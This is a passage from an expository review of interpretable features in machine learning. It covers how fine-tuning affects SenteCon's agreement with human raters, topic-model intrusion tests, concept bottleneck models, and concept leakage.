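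Before fine-tuning, replacing MPNet's 768 unnamed numbers with 52 named ones lowers accuracy. On MELD sentiment, SenteCon+ is 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the MPNet embedding, and plain SenteCon is 7.4 points less accurate. On MELD emotion, plain SenteCon does slightly worse than always guessing the most common label. After fine-tuning, the loss almost disappears. SenteCon+ is 0.3 points more accurate than the embedding on MELD sentiment, but that difference is about 8 of the 2,610 test lines, which is too small to be meaningful.

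The named features therefore gain more from fine-tuning than the embedding does. On MELD sentiment, the embedding improves by 2.8 points and SenteCon+ by 6.5. After fine-tuning, the 52 features, which have names like "family" and "money", predict the label as well as the whole embedding does, but they match human ratings of family and money less closely than before.

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy with a second lexicon, Empath. Its makers generated most of its 194 categories automatically from a few starting words each. The accuracy of SenteCon+ with Empath rose from 60.4 to 68.5 percent on MELD sentiment and from 88.3 to 95.0 percent on IMDb. Lin and Morency collected human ratings only for LIWC's topics, so the effect of fine-tuning on agreement for Empath's categories is unknown.

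### Two claims about two versions

The paper's abstract claims that SenteCon provides interpretability "at little to no cost to predictive performance" and that it beats existing interpretable features in both accuracy and agreement with people. The first claim is true of the fine-tuned versions, which are about as accurate as a fine-tuned embedding, and the second is true of the pre-trained versions. A reader of the abstract alone could easily assume that one version has all these advantages.

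Lin and Morency acknowledge in the body of the paper, and again in its limitations, that the gains from fine-tuning may come with a loss of interpretability. Yet in summarizing the accuracy results, they emphasize that with a fine-tuned encoder "we can clearly understand the relationship between these interpretable concepts and the target" without losing accuracy. This claim is harder to accept. Anyone can read the weights of the linear layer, but if agreement is the test of whether a feature is interpretable, this version does worse than the lexicons it was meant to improve on.

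The SenteCon paper recommends SenteCon+ with a pre-trained encoder where agreement with people is a priority, as in health care and psychology. In the table, this version is between 5 and 9 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuned SenteCon+ on the four classification tasks. It still achieves about two thirds of the fine-tuned version's gain over the LIWC word count on MELD sentiment (12.1 of 18.6 points), four fifths on SST and half on IMDb. That is a reasonable trade-off for a psychologist who studies what people talk about and doesn't need to predict labels as accurately as possible.

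### Limits of the result

The ratings cover 100 lines from one television comedy. On SST, IMDb and MOSI, Lin and Morency measured how much fine-tuning improved task performance but not how it changed agreement, so the larger accuracy gain on IMDb could have come with any amount of lost agreement, or none. Film reviews are also much longer than lines of dialogue, and people might rate them differently. Even for MELD, it is slightly uncertain whether the accuracy gain and the loss of agreement come from the same encoder, because Lin and Morency describe the encoder in the human comparison only as fine-tuned on MELD, which has separate labels for emotion and sentiment.

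The SenteCon study tested agreement with only one encoder, MPNet, although its other results show that the choice of encoder matters. With a pre-trained BERT, an older encoder of about the same size, plain SenteCon reached 58.7 percent on MELD emotion, higher than the 57.2 percent of fine-tuned SenteCon with MPNet. On MELD sentiment it reached 65.4 percent, which is closer to the fine-tuned result than to the 57.6 percent of the pre-trained MPNet version. If the BERT features agree with people as well as the pre-trained MPNet features do, most of the accuracy that fine-tuning added on this dataset was available without the loss of agreement. But nobody has compared the BERT features with the human ratings, and on SST the BERT version does worse than MPNet (81.3 against 86.5 percent).

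Another limit is that Lin and Morency report only the correlation across topics. Part of the fall in agreement could therefore come from shifts in the topics' average scores, which would not make any topic's scores less useful for distinguishing lines.

Lin and Morency write that it is not obvious why fine-tuning should lower agreement. They leave the cause to future work, along with the question of whether an extra term in training could preserve agreement. They also report a single accuracy for each configuration and do not indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. That variation is unlikely to matter for a gain of 6.5 points, but agreement might well have fallen by a different amount with a second fine-tuned encoder.

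### Follow-ups up to 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the human comparison by late 2026. Lin's curriculum vitae, dated April 2026, lists no later study of SenteCon's agreement with raters (Lin, 2026). Most of the later work it lists is on estimating cause and effect from text.

Some of that work uses SenteCon as a tool. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024), Lin, Morency and Eli Ben-Michael estimated the difference between two weight-loss drugs from Reddit posts, using SenteCon with Empath to summarize everything else in each post. The estimate came close to the result of a clinical trial, though its confidence interval was wide and included zero. They then left out categories such as "exercise" and "healing" one at a time to see how much explanatory power each omission removed. The category names matter here because leaving out "exercise" is informative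 only if its score tracks exercise. The study judged SenteCon by the quality of the estimates, not by new human ratings.

The depression study by Yeh and colleagues tests more directly what names contribute to accuracy. They replaced LIWC's features with substitutes, including a rotated version in which no single number corresponds to a category and one that randomly swapped LIWC profiles between participants. Across five collections, they found little evidence that the real features reliably improved classification. However, they kept their encoders fixed and warn against applying the conclusion to fine-tuned models, which are the ones at issue here.

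The lack of a replication is surprising, because the 31,200 ratings are public and Lin and Morency estimate that all their experiments together took around 20 hours on consumer graphics cards. A researcher could also use the ratings to calculate the correlation across texts for each topic, before and after fine-tuning. The main expense would be LIWC's word list, which is proprietary.

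## The same conflict in topic models and image classifiers

The SenteCon result comes from one encoder and 100 lines of dialogue. Researchers had reported a similar conflict in topic models fourteen years earlier, and others have since looked for it in image classifiers with named concepts. These studies measure agreement in different ways, and some find no relationship between accuracy and agreement rather than a conflict.

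### Topic models and held-out likelihood

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, without using labels or a lexicon. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and the model represents each document as a weighted mixture of topics. The topics have no names, so readers usually name a topic themselves after looking at its most probable words, such as "play", "film", "movie" and "theater".

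Researchers often judge these models by held-out likelihood, which is the probability that a trained model gives to the words of documents it was not trained on. The probability of a word in a document is

*p*(word | document) = Σ *p*(word | topic) × *p*(topic | document),

where the sum runs over all learned topics. Suppose an article is 70 percent about film and 30 percent about business, and "movie" has a probability of 0.02 in the film topic and 0.001 in the business topic. The probability of "movie" is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143, and its natural logarithm is −4.25. Averaging these logarithms over all the words gives a score that is better the closer it is to zero. Held-out likelihood takes the place of task accuracy here, although the task is to predict words instead of a label.

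In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models with a better likelihood also learn more meaningful topics. They used 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and set aside a fifth of each collection for testing. They compared three models that treat a document's topic weights differently. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits the weights of each document separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes the weights come from a common distribution in which the topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows topics to occur together, as genetics and disease might. The table gives the average log likelihood per word.

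| Collection | Learned topics | pLSI | LDA | CTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.338 | −7.321 | −7.334 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.283 | −7.276 | −7.265 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.238 | −7.248 | −7.247 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.538 | −7.526 | −7.533 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.475 | −7.463 | −7.439 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.436 | −7.427 | −7.387 |

CTM has the best likelihood in three of the six rows, LDA in two and pLSI in one. The differences are small. In the last row, CTM makes a typical word about 4 percent more probable than LDA does. CTM's lead is clearer in the average rank that a model gives to the words that actually occur, where it comes first in five of the six rows.

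### Finding the intruder

People cannot rate an article on a topic that has no name, so Chang and colleagues devised two tasks that don't require a name. In the first, word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of a learned topic, and the sixth is an intruder, which is improbable in that topic but probable in another. If the five words belong together, the intruder is easy to find, like "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The score, called model precision, is the share of people who pick the intruder, and it would average one in six if everyone guessed at random.

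One high-scoring LDA topic had the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis", which the model had placed in the topic, so at most one found the real intruder.

Word intrusion tests whether a learned topic could have a name, and topic intrusion tests whether the model assigns topics to the right documents. A person reads the title and first sentences of an article and sees four learned topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three have the highest weights for that article, and the fourth, the intruder, has a low weight. The person picks the topic that doesn't belong. The score for each answer is the logarithm of the intruder's weight minus the logarithm of the chosen topic's weight. If the intruder has a weight of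 0.01 and the person picks a topic with a weight of 0.20, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. A correct answer scores 0. The model did well on the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

Of the two tasks, topic intrusion is closer to a correlation across topics, because it tests whether people and the model agree on which topics suit a single document. It is coarser than a correlation, since people only separate one topic from three others. Neither task corresponds to a correlation across texts.

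Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, completed each set of ten questions. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases. CTM generally did worst on both tasks, despite its better predictions. Chang and colleagues also plotted each model's human scores against likelihood. Word intrusion scores tended to fall as likelihood rose for every model. For topic intrusion, only CTM's scores clearly fell, while those of LDA and pLSI stayed nearly constant.

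These trend lines are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they appear. Each model has only three versions per collection, with 50, 100 and 150 learned topics, and in the table likelihood improves with every increase in that number. A line may therefore slope downward only because people find narrow topics harder to recognize than broad ones. Comparing different models with the same number of topics avoids this problem, but Chang and colleagues point out another. CTM's topics are correlated, so the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one on display, which makes the question harder. The study is good evidence that a better likelihood doesn't guarantee more meaningful topics, but weaker evidence that improving the likelihood makes topics less meaningful. It also led other researchers to develop automatic coherence scores as a cheaper substitute for the human tasks.

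### Naming attributes of birds and scenes

Image researchers encountered this conflict when they began to recognize objects through attributes such as "striped". Panousis and Marcos recount that early systems predicted each attribute separately and then inferred the object. From about 2013, methods that optimized the final classification became more accurate, but they often predicted the individual attributes less well. Classifiers also did well on attributes that are not visible in an image, because they relied on the surroundings.

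Panousis and Marcos tested whether concept bottleneck models show the same conflict, using two collections with human annotations for every image. CUB has 11,780 photographs of 200 bird species and 312 attributes, such as "wing color black". SUN has 14,340 photographs of 700 kinds of scene and 102 attributes, a few of which, such as "scary", are not strictly visual.

Their models score every attribute for each image and select a few. A linear layer then predicts the species or scene from the selected scores alone. The scores come either from CLIP, which compares the image with the attribute's name, or from a predictor trained on the human annotations. The selection step learns only from the class labels, so nothing rewards it for choosing attributes that are really present. Three methods keep the selection small. The ℓ₁ method penalizes the total strength of the selected attributes, the ℓ₀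 method penalizes their number, and the Bernoulli method treats each selection as a coin toss with a learned probability.

The table shows results with the larger of two CLIP encoders. Precision here is the share of selected attributes that the annotators also marked, and binary accuracy covers all attributes.

| Source of scores | Selection | Birds: task accuracy (%) | Birds: precision | Birds: binary accuracy (%) | Scenes: task accuracy (%) | Scenes: precision |
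|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ℓ₁ | 68.8 | 0.175 | 88.2 | 60.2 | 0.152 |
| CLIP | ℓ₀ | 83.2 | 0.153 | 78.5 | 65.1 | 0.104 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4 | 0.182 | 87.1 | 62.0 | 0.131 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ₁ | 77.3 | 0.474 | 89.6 | 57.3 | 0.232 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ₀ | 80.0 | 0.339 | 84.8 | 59.7 | 0.270 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5 | 0.538 | 90.2 | 56.4 | 0.345 |

The most accurate model for birds identifies the species with 83.2 percent accuracy, but the precision of its attributes is 0.153. It selects about 51 attributes per image, of which about 8 are right, so its explanations are mostly false statements about the bird. The most precise model selects about 11 attributes, of which about 6 are right, and its accuracy is 77.5 percent.

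The two models in this comparison get their attribute scores from different sources, so the comparison doesn't show that training for accuracy destroyed the meaning of the attributes. CLIP's scores for bird attributes were poor before any selection. Panousis and Marcos measured them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that an image with the attribute scores higher than an image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, CLIP reached 0.565, and the trained predictor reached 0.859.

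Comparisons are fairer between rows whose scores come from the same source. For birds, the ℓ₀ method is then the most accurate and the least precise with both CLIP's scores and the trained predictor's. For scenes, this is true only with CLIP's scores. Part of this pattern comes from the length of the lists, since the ℓ₀ method selects several times as many bird attributes as the other methods. A longer list gives the linear layer more attributes to use, but the additional ones are less likely to be right.

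### Why binary accuracy hides the difference

A model can reach high binary accuracy just by leaving out rare attributes, like the earlier model that always answered "no". Annotators marked only 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes in two example images from Panousis and Marcos, so a model that selected nothing would score about 90 percent, as high as the best model in the table.

Binary accuracy hides a large difference between the two Bernoulli models for birds. With CLIP's scores, the model selects about 14 attributes and gets 2 or 3 right, while with the trained predictor it selects about 11 and gets 6 right. An attribute selected with the trained predictor is therefore three times as likely to be correct. But the binary accuracies are only three percentage points apart, because both models correctly leave out more than 270 absent attributes.

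Panousis and Marcos propose a score called Clarity to make such differences visible. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1: precision *P*, task accuracy *A*, and sparsity *S*, the share of attributes that the model leaves out. The formula is

Clarity = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*).

The harmonic mean for the most precise bird model is 3 / (1/0.966 + 1/0.538 + 1/0.775), or 0.72. For the most accurate model, it is 0.33. Their ordinary averages, 0.76 and 0.61, are much closer together. The harmonic mean stays near its smallest component, so high accuracy can't make up for false explanations.

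Clarity is useful for choosing a model but not for studying the conflict between accuracy and agreement, because a rise in Clarity could come from either. It also does not account for attributes that the model misses. The most precise bird model misses about four fifths of the attributes that the annotators marked, which may be acceptable in a short explanation but not in a description of the bird.

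### The trust study

To test whether Clarity matches what people want from an explanation, Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants 30 images each. Beside each image, they listed the attributes the model had selected, with a number and a color showing how strongly each attribute supported or opposed the classification. Participants used this list to judge whether the model had classified the image correctly, on a five-point scale from "I'm almost sure it's WRONG" (−2) to "I'm almost sure it's RIGHT" (2). A model's trust score is the average rating over all participants and images.

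| Measure | Correlation with trust | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Task accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

The *p*-values imply that these correlations cover only eight models. That is enough to show that people put more trust in models whose selected attributes are correct, but not that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.86 to 0.99 for Clarity and from 0.70 to 0.99 for precision. Leaving sparsity out of Clarity gave the same correlation with trust. The negative correlation for task accuracy is compatible with anything from a strong negative relation to a weak positive one.

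Trust in this study is a form of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating as faithfulness. The score rises whenever participants believe that a classification is right, whether or not it is. Measuring how often participants could tell right classifications from wrong ones would be more informative, because a good explanation should lower their trust when the model has made a mistake.

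### When accuracy and agreement are unrelated

Researchers often describe two different findings as a trade-off. The first is that accuracy rises as agreement falls, so a developer who wants more of one has to give up some of the other. The second is that accuracy does not predict agreement, so a developer can choose, among equally accurate models, the one whose features best match their names.

Panousis and Marcos found a conflict between task accuracy and precision for scenes but not for birds. The two measures correlate at −0.86 across the six scene models and at 0.12 across the six bird models. Replacing CLIP's scores with those of the trained predictor triples the precision of the Bernoulli model for birds and slightly raises its accuracy, but it requires annotating thousands of images. Sparse-CBM, an existing method they tested on the same bird attributes, had both low precision (0.10)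 and low accuracy, identifying only 34.2 percent of the species. They note that some of the existing methods were designed for much larger sets of concepts, so the test may be unfair to them.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of replacing human annotators with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. They first compared the model's labels with expert labels. On the bird dataset, the object detector Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labeled with attributes such as "eyeglasses", LLaVA did best, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, CLIP gave the most precise labels, but its precision was only 0.32 and its recall 0.30. Debole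 and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the photographs in the training data, since the concepts themselves are ordinary colors and shapes.

They then trained concept bottleneck models on these labels and compared them with a model trained on expert labels. The task was to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, identify the celebrity's gender in CelebA and identify the bird's species in CUB. In the table, "task" is the F1 score for the final label and "concepts" is the average AUC against expert annotations.

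| Source of concept labels (method) | Shapes3D: task | Shapes3D: concepts | CelebA: task | CelebA: concepts | Birds: task | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
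| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Label-free CBM identifies birds nearly as well as the expert-trained model, although its concepts fit the expert annotations far less well. Across the five models, the correlation between task performance and concept fit is 0.70 on Shapes3D, −0.75 on CelebA and 0.45 on birds. With only five models, none of these correlations is statistically significant, and their signs differ, so they do not support a general trade-off. Debole and colleagues likewise conclude that task performance and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

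A concept score of 0.25 AUC would ordinarily mean that a model usually ranks images without the concept above images with it, which is worse than guessing. It would be strange for so many models to do this, so the scores may have been calculated in a nonstandard way. The order of the models is probably more informative than their exact scores.

Other experiments show that accuracy can depend little on the concepts' names. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with meaningless random combinations of an encoder's output. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

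Schmalwasser and colleagues also used artificial images of single objects whose true shape, color and texture were known. A model with concept labels from CLIP predicted the concepts with only 56 percent accuracy but identified 99 percent of the objects, because its final layer had learned to work with the wrong concept scores. When they replaced that layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to objects, the model identified only 54 percent of the objects.

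In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) classified photographs into 100 categories with more than 85 percent accuracy using concepts such as "jurisprudentes", from an article on Roman law, and even random strings of letters. These models had one linear layer before the concepts and another after them, and two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, whatever the concepts between them are called. In models with a nonlinear step before the concepts, switching from relevant concepts to random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The design of the model therefore partly determines how much accuracy depends on the choice of concepts.

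Accuracy and concept prediction can also improve together. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) reports higher accuracy than earlier concept bottleneck models at the same sparsity, as well as better concept predictions. However, a language model that can process images annotated the concepts, so these results are not direct evidence of agreement with people.

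### Where accuracy on the bird dataset comes from

These comparisons all assume that the annotations are correct. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the annotations of the bird dataset, the standard test for concept bottleneck models. Most researchers use a version with 112 attributes in which a majority vote decides the labels of each species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same labels, including those for the tail when the tail is out of the picture.

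These species labels match what annotators marked in individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. A model that reproduced the annotators' marks exactly would score about 82 percent against them. The ordinary concept bottleneck model in the audit scores 94.8 percent. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score that high only by recognizing the species and assigning its typical attributes. On this dataset, very high agreement with the labels is a sign that the features do not describe the individual photograph.

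They also trained classifiers on the annotators' labels for each photograph alone. The best one identified species with 37.5 percent accuracy, about half the 72.6 percent that the ordinary concept bottleneck model reached. A model that relied only on the attributes could do better than 37.5 percent, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and yes/no labels omit shades of color and shape. But the gap suggests that much of the usual accuracy comes from information that the attributes, as people recorded them, don't contain.

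Saralajew and colleagues built models to trace this information. Each attribute score in these models depends on a single small patch of the photograph, so a score for wing color can't draw on the whole bird. They measured task accuracy by training a linear layer on the finished attribute scores. Concept accuracy is agreement with the species labels.

| What an attribute score can depend on | Training | Task accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) |
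|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Attributes only | 72.1 | 95.8 |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Attributes only | 42.8 | 90.4 |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | Attributes only | 32.0 | 84.0 |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | Attributes only | 15.9 | 76.2 |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Attributes and species | 55.0 | 70.6 |

In the first four rows, task accuracy and concept accuracy fall together, so among these models alone, better concepts go with better predictions. Very small patches also make some attributes, such as a pattern across a whole wing, impossible to recognize.

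Even with small patches, scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues located the patch that produced each attribute score in the 33-pixel model. The patch was near the right part for 80 percent of head attributes but only 18 percent of body attributes. The model often inferred the color of the body from the head, which is the best clue to the species. When they trained the model on the labels of individual photographs instead, the figures were 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body.

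The last row of the table is the closest to the SenteCon experiment, because it keeps the encoder and attributes of the second row and changes only the training. Training on the species labels as well raised task accuracy by 12 percentage points and lowered concept accuracy by 20. Both changes are much larger than the variation of 3 to 4 points between repeated runs. The AUC for the attributes also fell, from 83.2 to 72.4 percent, so the drop in concept accuracy is not a side effect of how binary accuracy treats rare attributes. The same kind of model became more accurate at the task as its features matched their named attributes less well, which the comparisons between different models could not establish.

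Even this result concerns species labels, not what people saw in each photograph. The result is less clear when the models are compared on the labels of individual photographs. The ordinary concept bottleneck model, which learns attributes and species together, had a species accuracy of 58.2 percent, against 25.2 percent for the 33-pixel model trained only on attributes. The ordinary model's attribute scores had a lower AUC (64.0 against 70.2 percent) but a higher binary accuracy (80.2 against 74.8 percent). The two models also use different encoders and crop the photographs differently, so we can't attribute the difference in AUC to training alone.

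## Why training for a task can pull a feature away from its name

Nobody has established why fine-tuning lowered SenteCon's agreement with human raters, but research on concept bottleneck models and on neural networks in general suggests several explanations. Some have more evidence than others, and they differ on whether the information that people rate is gone from the model or only harder to extract.

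### What the training objective rewards

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which in ordinary fine-tuning depends only on errors in predicting the label. If giving cheerful lines higher "family" scores improves the predictions, training will raise those scores, even if nobody in the lines mentions a relative.

A concept bottleneck model can add a second term. In joint training, the two parts of the model learn together, and the loss is

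*L* = *L*(task) + λ × *L*(concepts).

The first term measures errors in the label, the second measures how far the named features are from human annotations, and the weight λ sets their relative importance. Suppose that a text has the label 1, people rate it 0.2 for anger, and the model uses its anger score *z* directly as its prediction. With squared errors, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ(0.2 − *z*)², which is smallest at

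*z* = (1 + 0.2λ) / (1 + λ).

For λ = 9 the best score is 0.28, close to the human rating. It rises to 0.60 for λ = 1 and to 1 for λ = 0, where the "anger" score is a copy of the label. If the human rating had also been 1, the best score would have been 1 for any λ. The two terms conflict only where the concepts, as people rate them, are not enough to produce the label.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the two extremes of λ. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network that is not trained to predict the concepts. As λ grows, training approaches the sequential method, in which developers train the concept predictor first and then fit the label predictor to its output. SenteCon's fine-tuning corresponds to λ = 0, so its features start out with a reasonable meaning, but the loss does not penalize them for drifting away from it.

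This is true by construction, but it only explains why features can drift. The original experiments with the joint loss show that they need not drift far. On the bird photographs, joint training with λ = 0.01 had a species error of 19.9 percent, against 24.3 percent for sequential training, and an attribute error of 3.1 percent, against 3.4 percent. This λ is less extreme than it looks because the loss sums over 112 attributes, which together weigh about as much as the species. Every photograph of a species also has the same attribute labels, so a model that recognizes species better can match more of those labels. On knee X-rays, where radiologists assessed each image separately, joint and sequential training predicted arthritis severity equally well, and joint training was slightly worse on the concepts.

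### Leakage

A feature that drifts toward the label carries information that its name doesn't mention. Researchers call this leakage and define it in several ways. The simplest definition uses accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapt a measure from earlier work:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0).

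Their example is a collection of small photographs of clothing with eight concepts, one of which is "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a classifier given only the true concepts could not tell them apart and would reach at most 60.00 percent accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.19 percent, about 31 points higher. It still predicted the concepts with 96.74 percent accuracy, so the extra information must have been in the exact values of the concept scores.

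The other common definition uses information theory. The entropy *H*(*y*) measures uncertainty about the label *y*, in bits, and *H*(*y* | *c*) is the uncertainty that remains once the true concepts *c* are known. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the further reduction in uncertainty from the model's concept scores *ĉ*:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*).

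Suppose half the lines with the same human rating for anger are positive and half are negative. Knowing the rating then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about a line's label. If the model's anger score lets us guess each label with 90 percent certainty, 0.47 bits remain, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

If the true concepts determine the label completely, both measures are zero whatever the individual features contain, because no classifier can beat the true concepts and no uncertainty about the label remains to reduce. This is the case for the bird photographs with species-level labels, so both measures would be zero even if a "leg color" score were actually a guess at the species.

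Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, avoid this by looking at each concept separately. Their score for concept *i* is

CTL*ᵢ* = max(0, [*I*(*ĉᵢ*; *y*) − *I*(*cᵢ*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *I*(*cᵢ*; *y*) is the information that the true concept gives about the label. This catches the leg-color score if it predicts the species better than real leg color does. But the score compares amounts of information, so it misses a feature that has exchanged its own information about the label for an equal amount of some other kind.

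### From the early demonstrations to later measurement

Two papers from 2021 made leakage a subject of research. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis from a single concept at a time. Models given only the true value of that concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The single feature evidently carried much of the information the other nine would have supplied. Sequentially trained models did about as well as models given the true concept, so Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the leakage to joint training.

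Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concept network is not trained for the task. They trained a network to recognize two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to decide from these two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were truly "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent. The scores helped because each one reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", which varies with the image's other properties.

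In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had annotations for only two. A network given the true values of those two predicted the label with an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two features partly predicted the third concept (AUC of about 0.75).

The digit experiment implies that SenteCon has some leakage before any fine-tuning. A pre-trained topic score already reflects much about a sentence besides its topic. So leakage can explain the fall in agreement only if fine-tuning increases it.

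Parisini and colleagues later trained models with different values of λ and found more leakage at lower values. Some leakage remained at high values, and above about λ = 10 training often went wrong. Leakage also increased when they removed concepts that the task needed (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when they used a linear layer for a task that is not linear in the concepts (7 of 9). Features with a wide range of possible values leaked more than features close to a plain yes or no. These results suggest that SenteCon with a fine-tuned encoder would leak too, since it has most of these risk factors. Its scores are continuous, its final layer is linear, no term in its loss preserves the topics' meanings, and its 52 topics probably don't cover everything that determines sentiment. But this is an extrapolation, because most of the models in these experiments were concept bottleneck models with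 some supervision of the concepts, on artificial data.

A high λ cannot guarantee clean features, because the concept loss trains a feature to predict its concept but not to exclude everything else, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. If a feature scores angry lines 0.7 when they have one label and 0.9 when they have another, both scores mean "angry", but they also reveal the label. Almudévar and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, *I*(*Zⱼ*; *X* | *Cⱼ*) = 0, under which the feature contains no further information about the input once the true concept is known.

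### How much leakage lowers agreement

Leakage is different from loss of agreement. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on computer-generated shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01, that both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the λ = 0.1 model stayed as accurate as a classifier trained on true concepts, but the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points short. Its final layer depended on details of the concept scores that the true concepts lack, even though its features would have scored perfectly on any yes/no measure of agreement.

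A correlation is more sensitive, because it uses the exact values, but a small leak barely affects it either. Suppose a feature is *z* = *c* + *ks*, where *c* is the human rating, *s* is information about the label, and the two are uncorrelated with a variance of 1. The correlation between *z* and *c* across texts is then

*r* = 1 / √(1 + *k*²).

The correlation is 0.995 for *k* = 0.1, 0.71 for *k* = 1, and 0.45 for *k* = 2. Leakage therefore seriously reduces agreement only when the leaked part is about as large as the part the name describes.

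Whether smaller leaks matter depends on what people do with the features. Some researchers consider leakage benign if people can still correct a model's concepts without making its predictions worse, and have proposed two conditions on where the extra information is. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that these conditions are not enough. They construct cases that satisfy one condition exactly and the other as closely as one likes, yet replacing a wrong concept with the right one still increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof does not show that such cases are common, though the paper also reports that corrections do more harm when the set of concepts is incomplete.

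### When only the label is left

Leakage adds information to a feature, but fine-tuning could also remove information that was already there, because predicting sentiment alone does not require distinguishing food from death. An idealized case illustrates what would follow for features like SenteCon's, though it is not a finding about SenteCon.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the embedding of every text *x*, scaled to length 1, lies close to

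*m* + *s*(*x*)*u*,

where *m* and *u* are fixed vectors and *s*(*x*) is a single number, the sentiment of the text. A topic's score is the cosine between this embedding and the topic's centroid. If *cᵢ* is the centroid of topic *i*, also scaled to length 1, the score is

*cᵢ* · (*m* + *s*(*x*)*u*) = *cᵢ* · *m* + *s*(*x*)(*cᵢ* · *u*) = *aᵢ* + *bᵢs*(*x*).

Every topic score now has the form *aᵢ* + *bᵢs*(*x*), where *s*(*x*) is the text's sentiment. A linear layer with weights *wᵢ* computes Σ*wᵢaᵢ* + *s*(*x*)Σ*wᵢbᵢ*, so it can recover *s*(*x*), and with it the label, as long as at least one *bᵢ* is not zero. But two texts with the same sentiment get the same score for every topic, whatever they are about.

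The same encoder also embeds the words used to compute the centroids. If those embeddings also lie on the line, a topic's centroid before scaling is *m* + *s̄ᵢu*, where *s̄ᵢ* is the average sentiment of the topic's words. The centroids then differ only in how positive their topics' words are.

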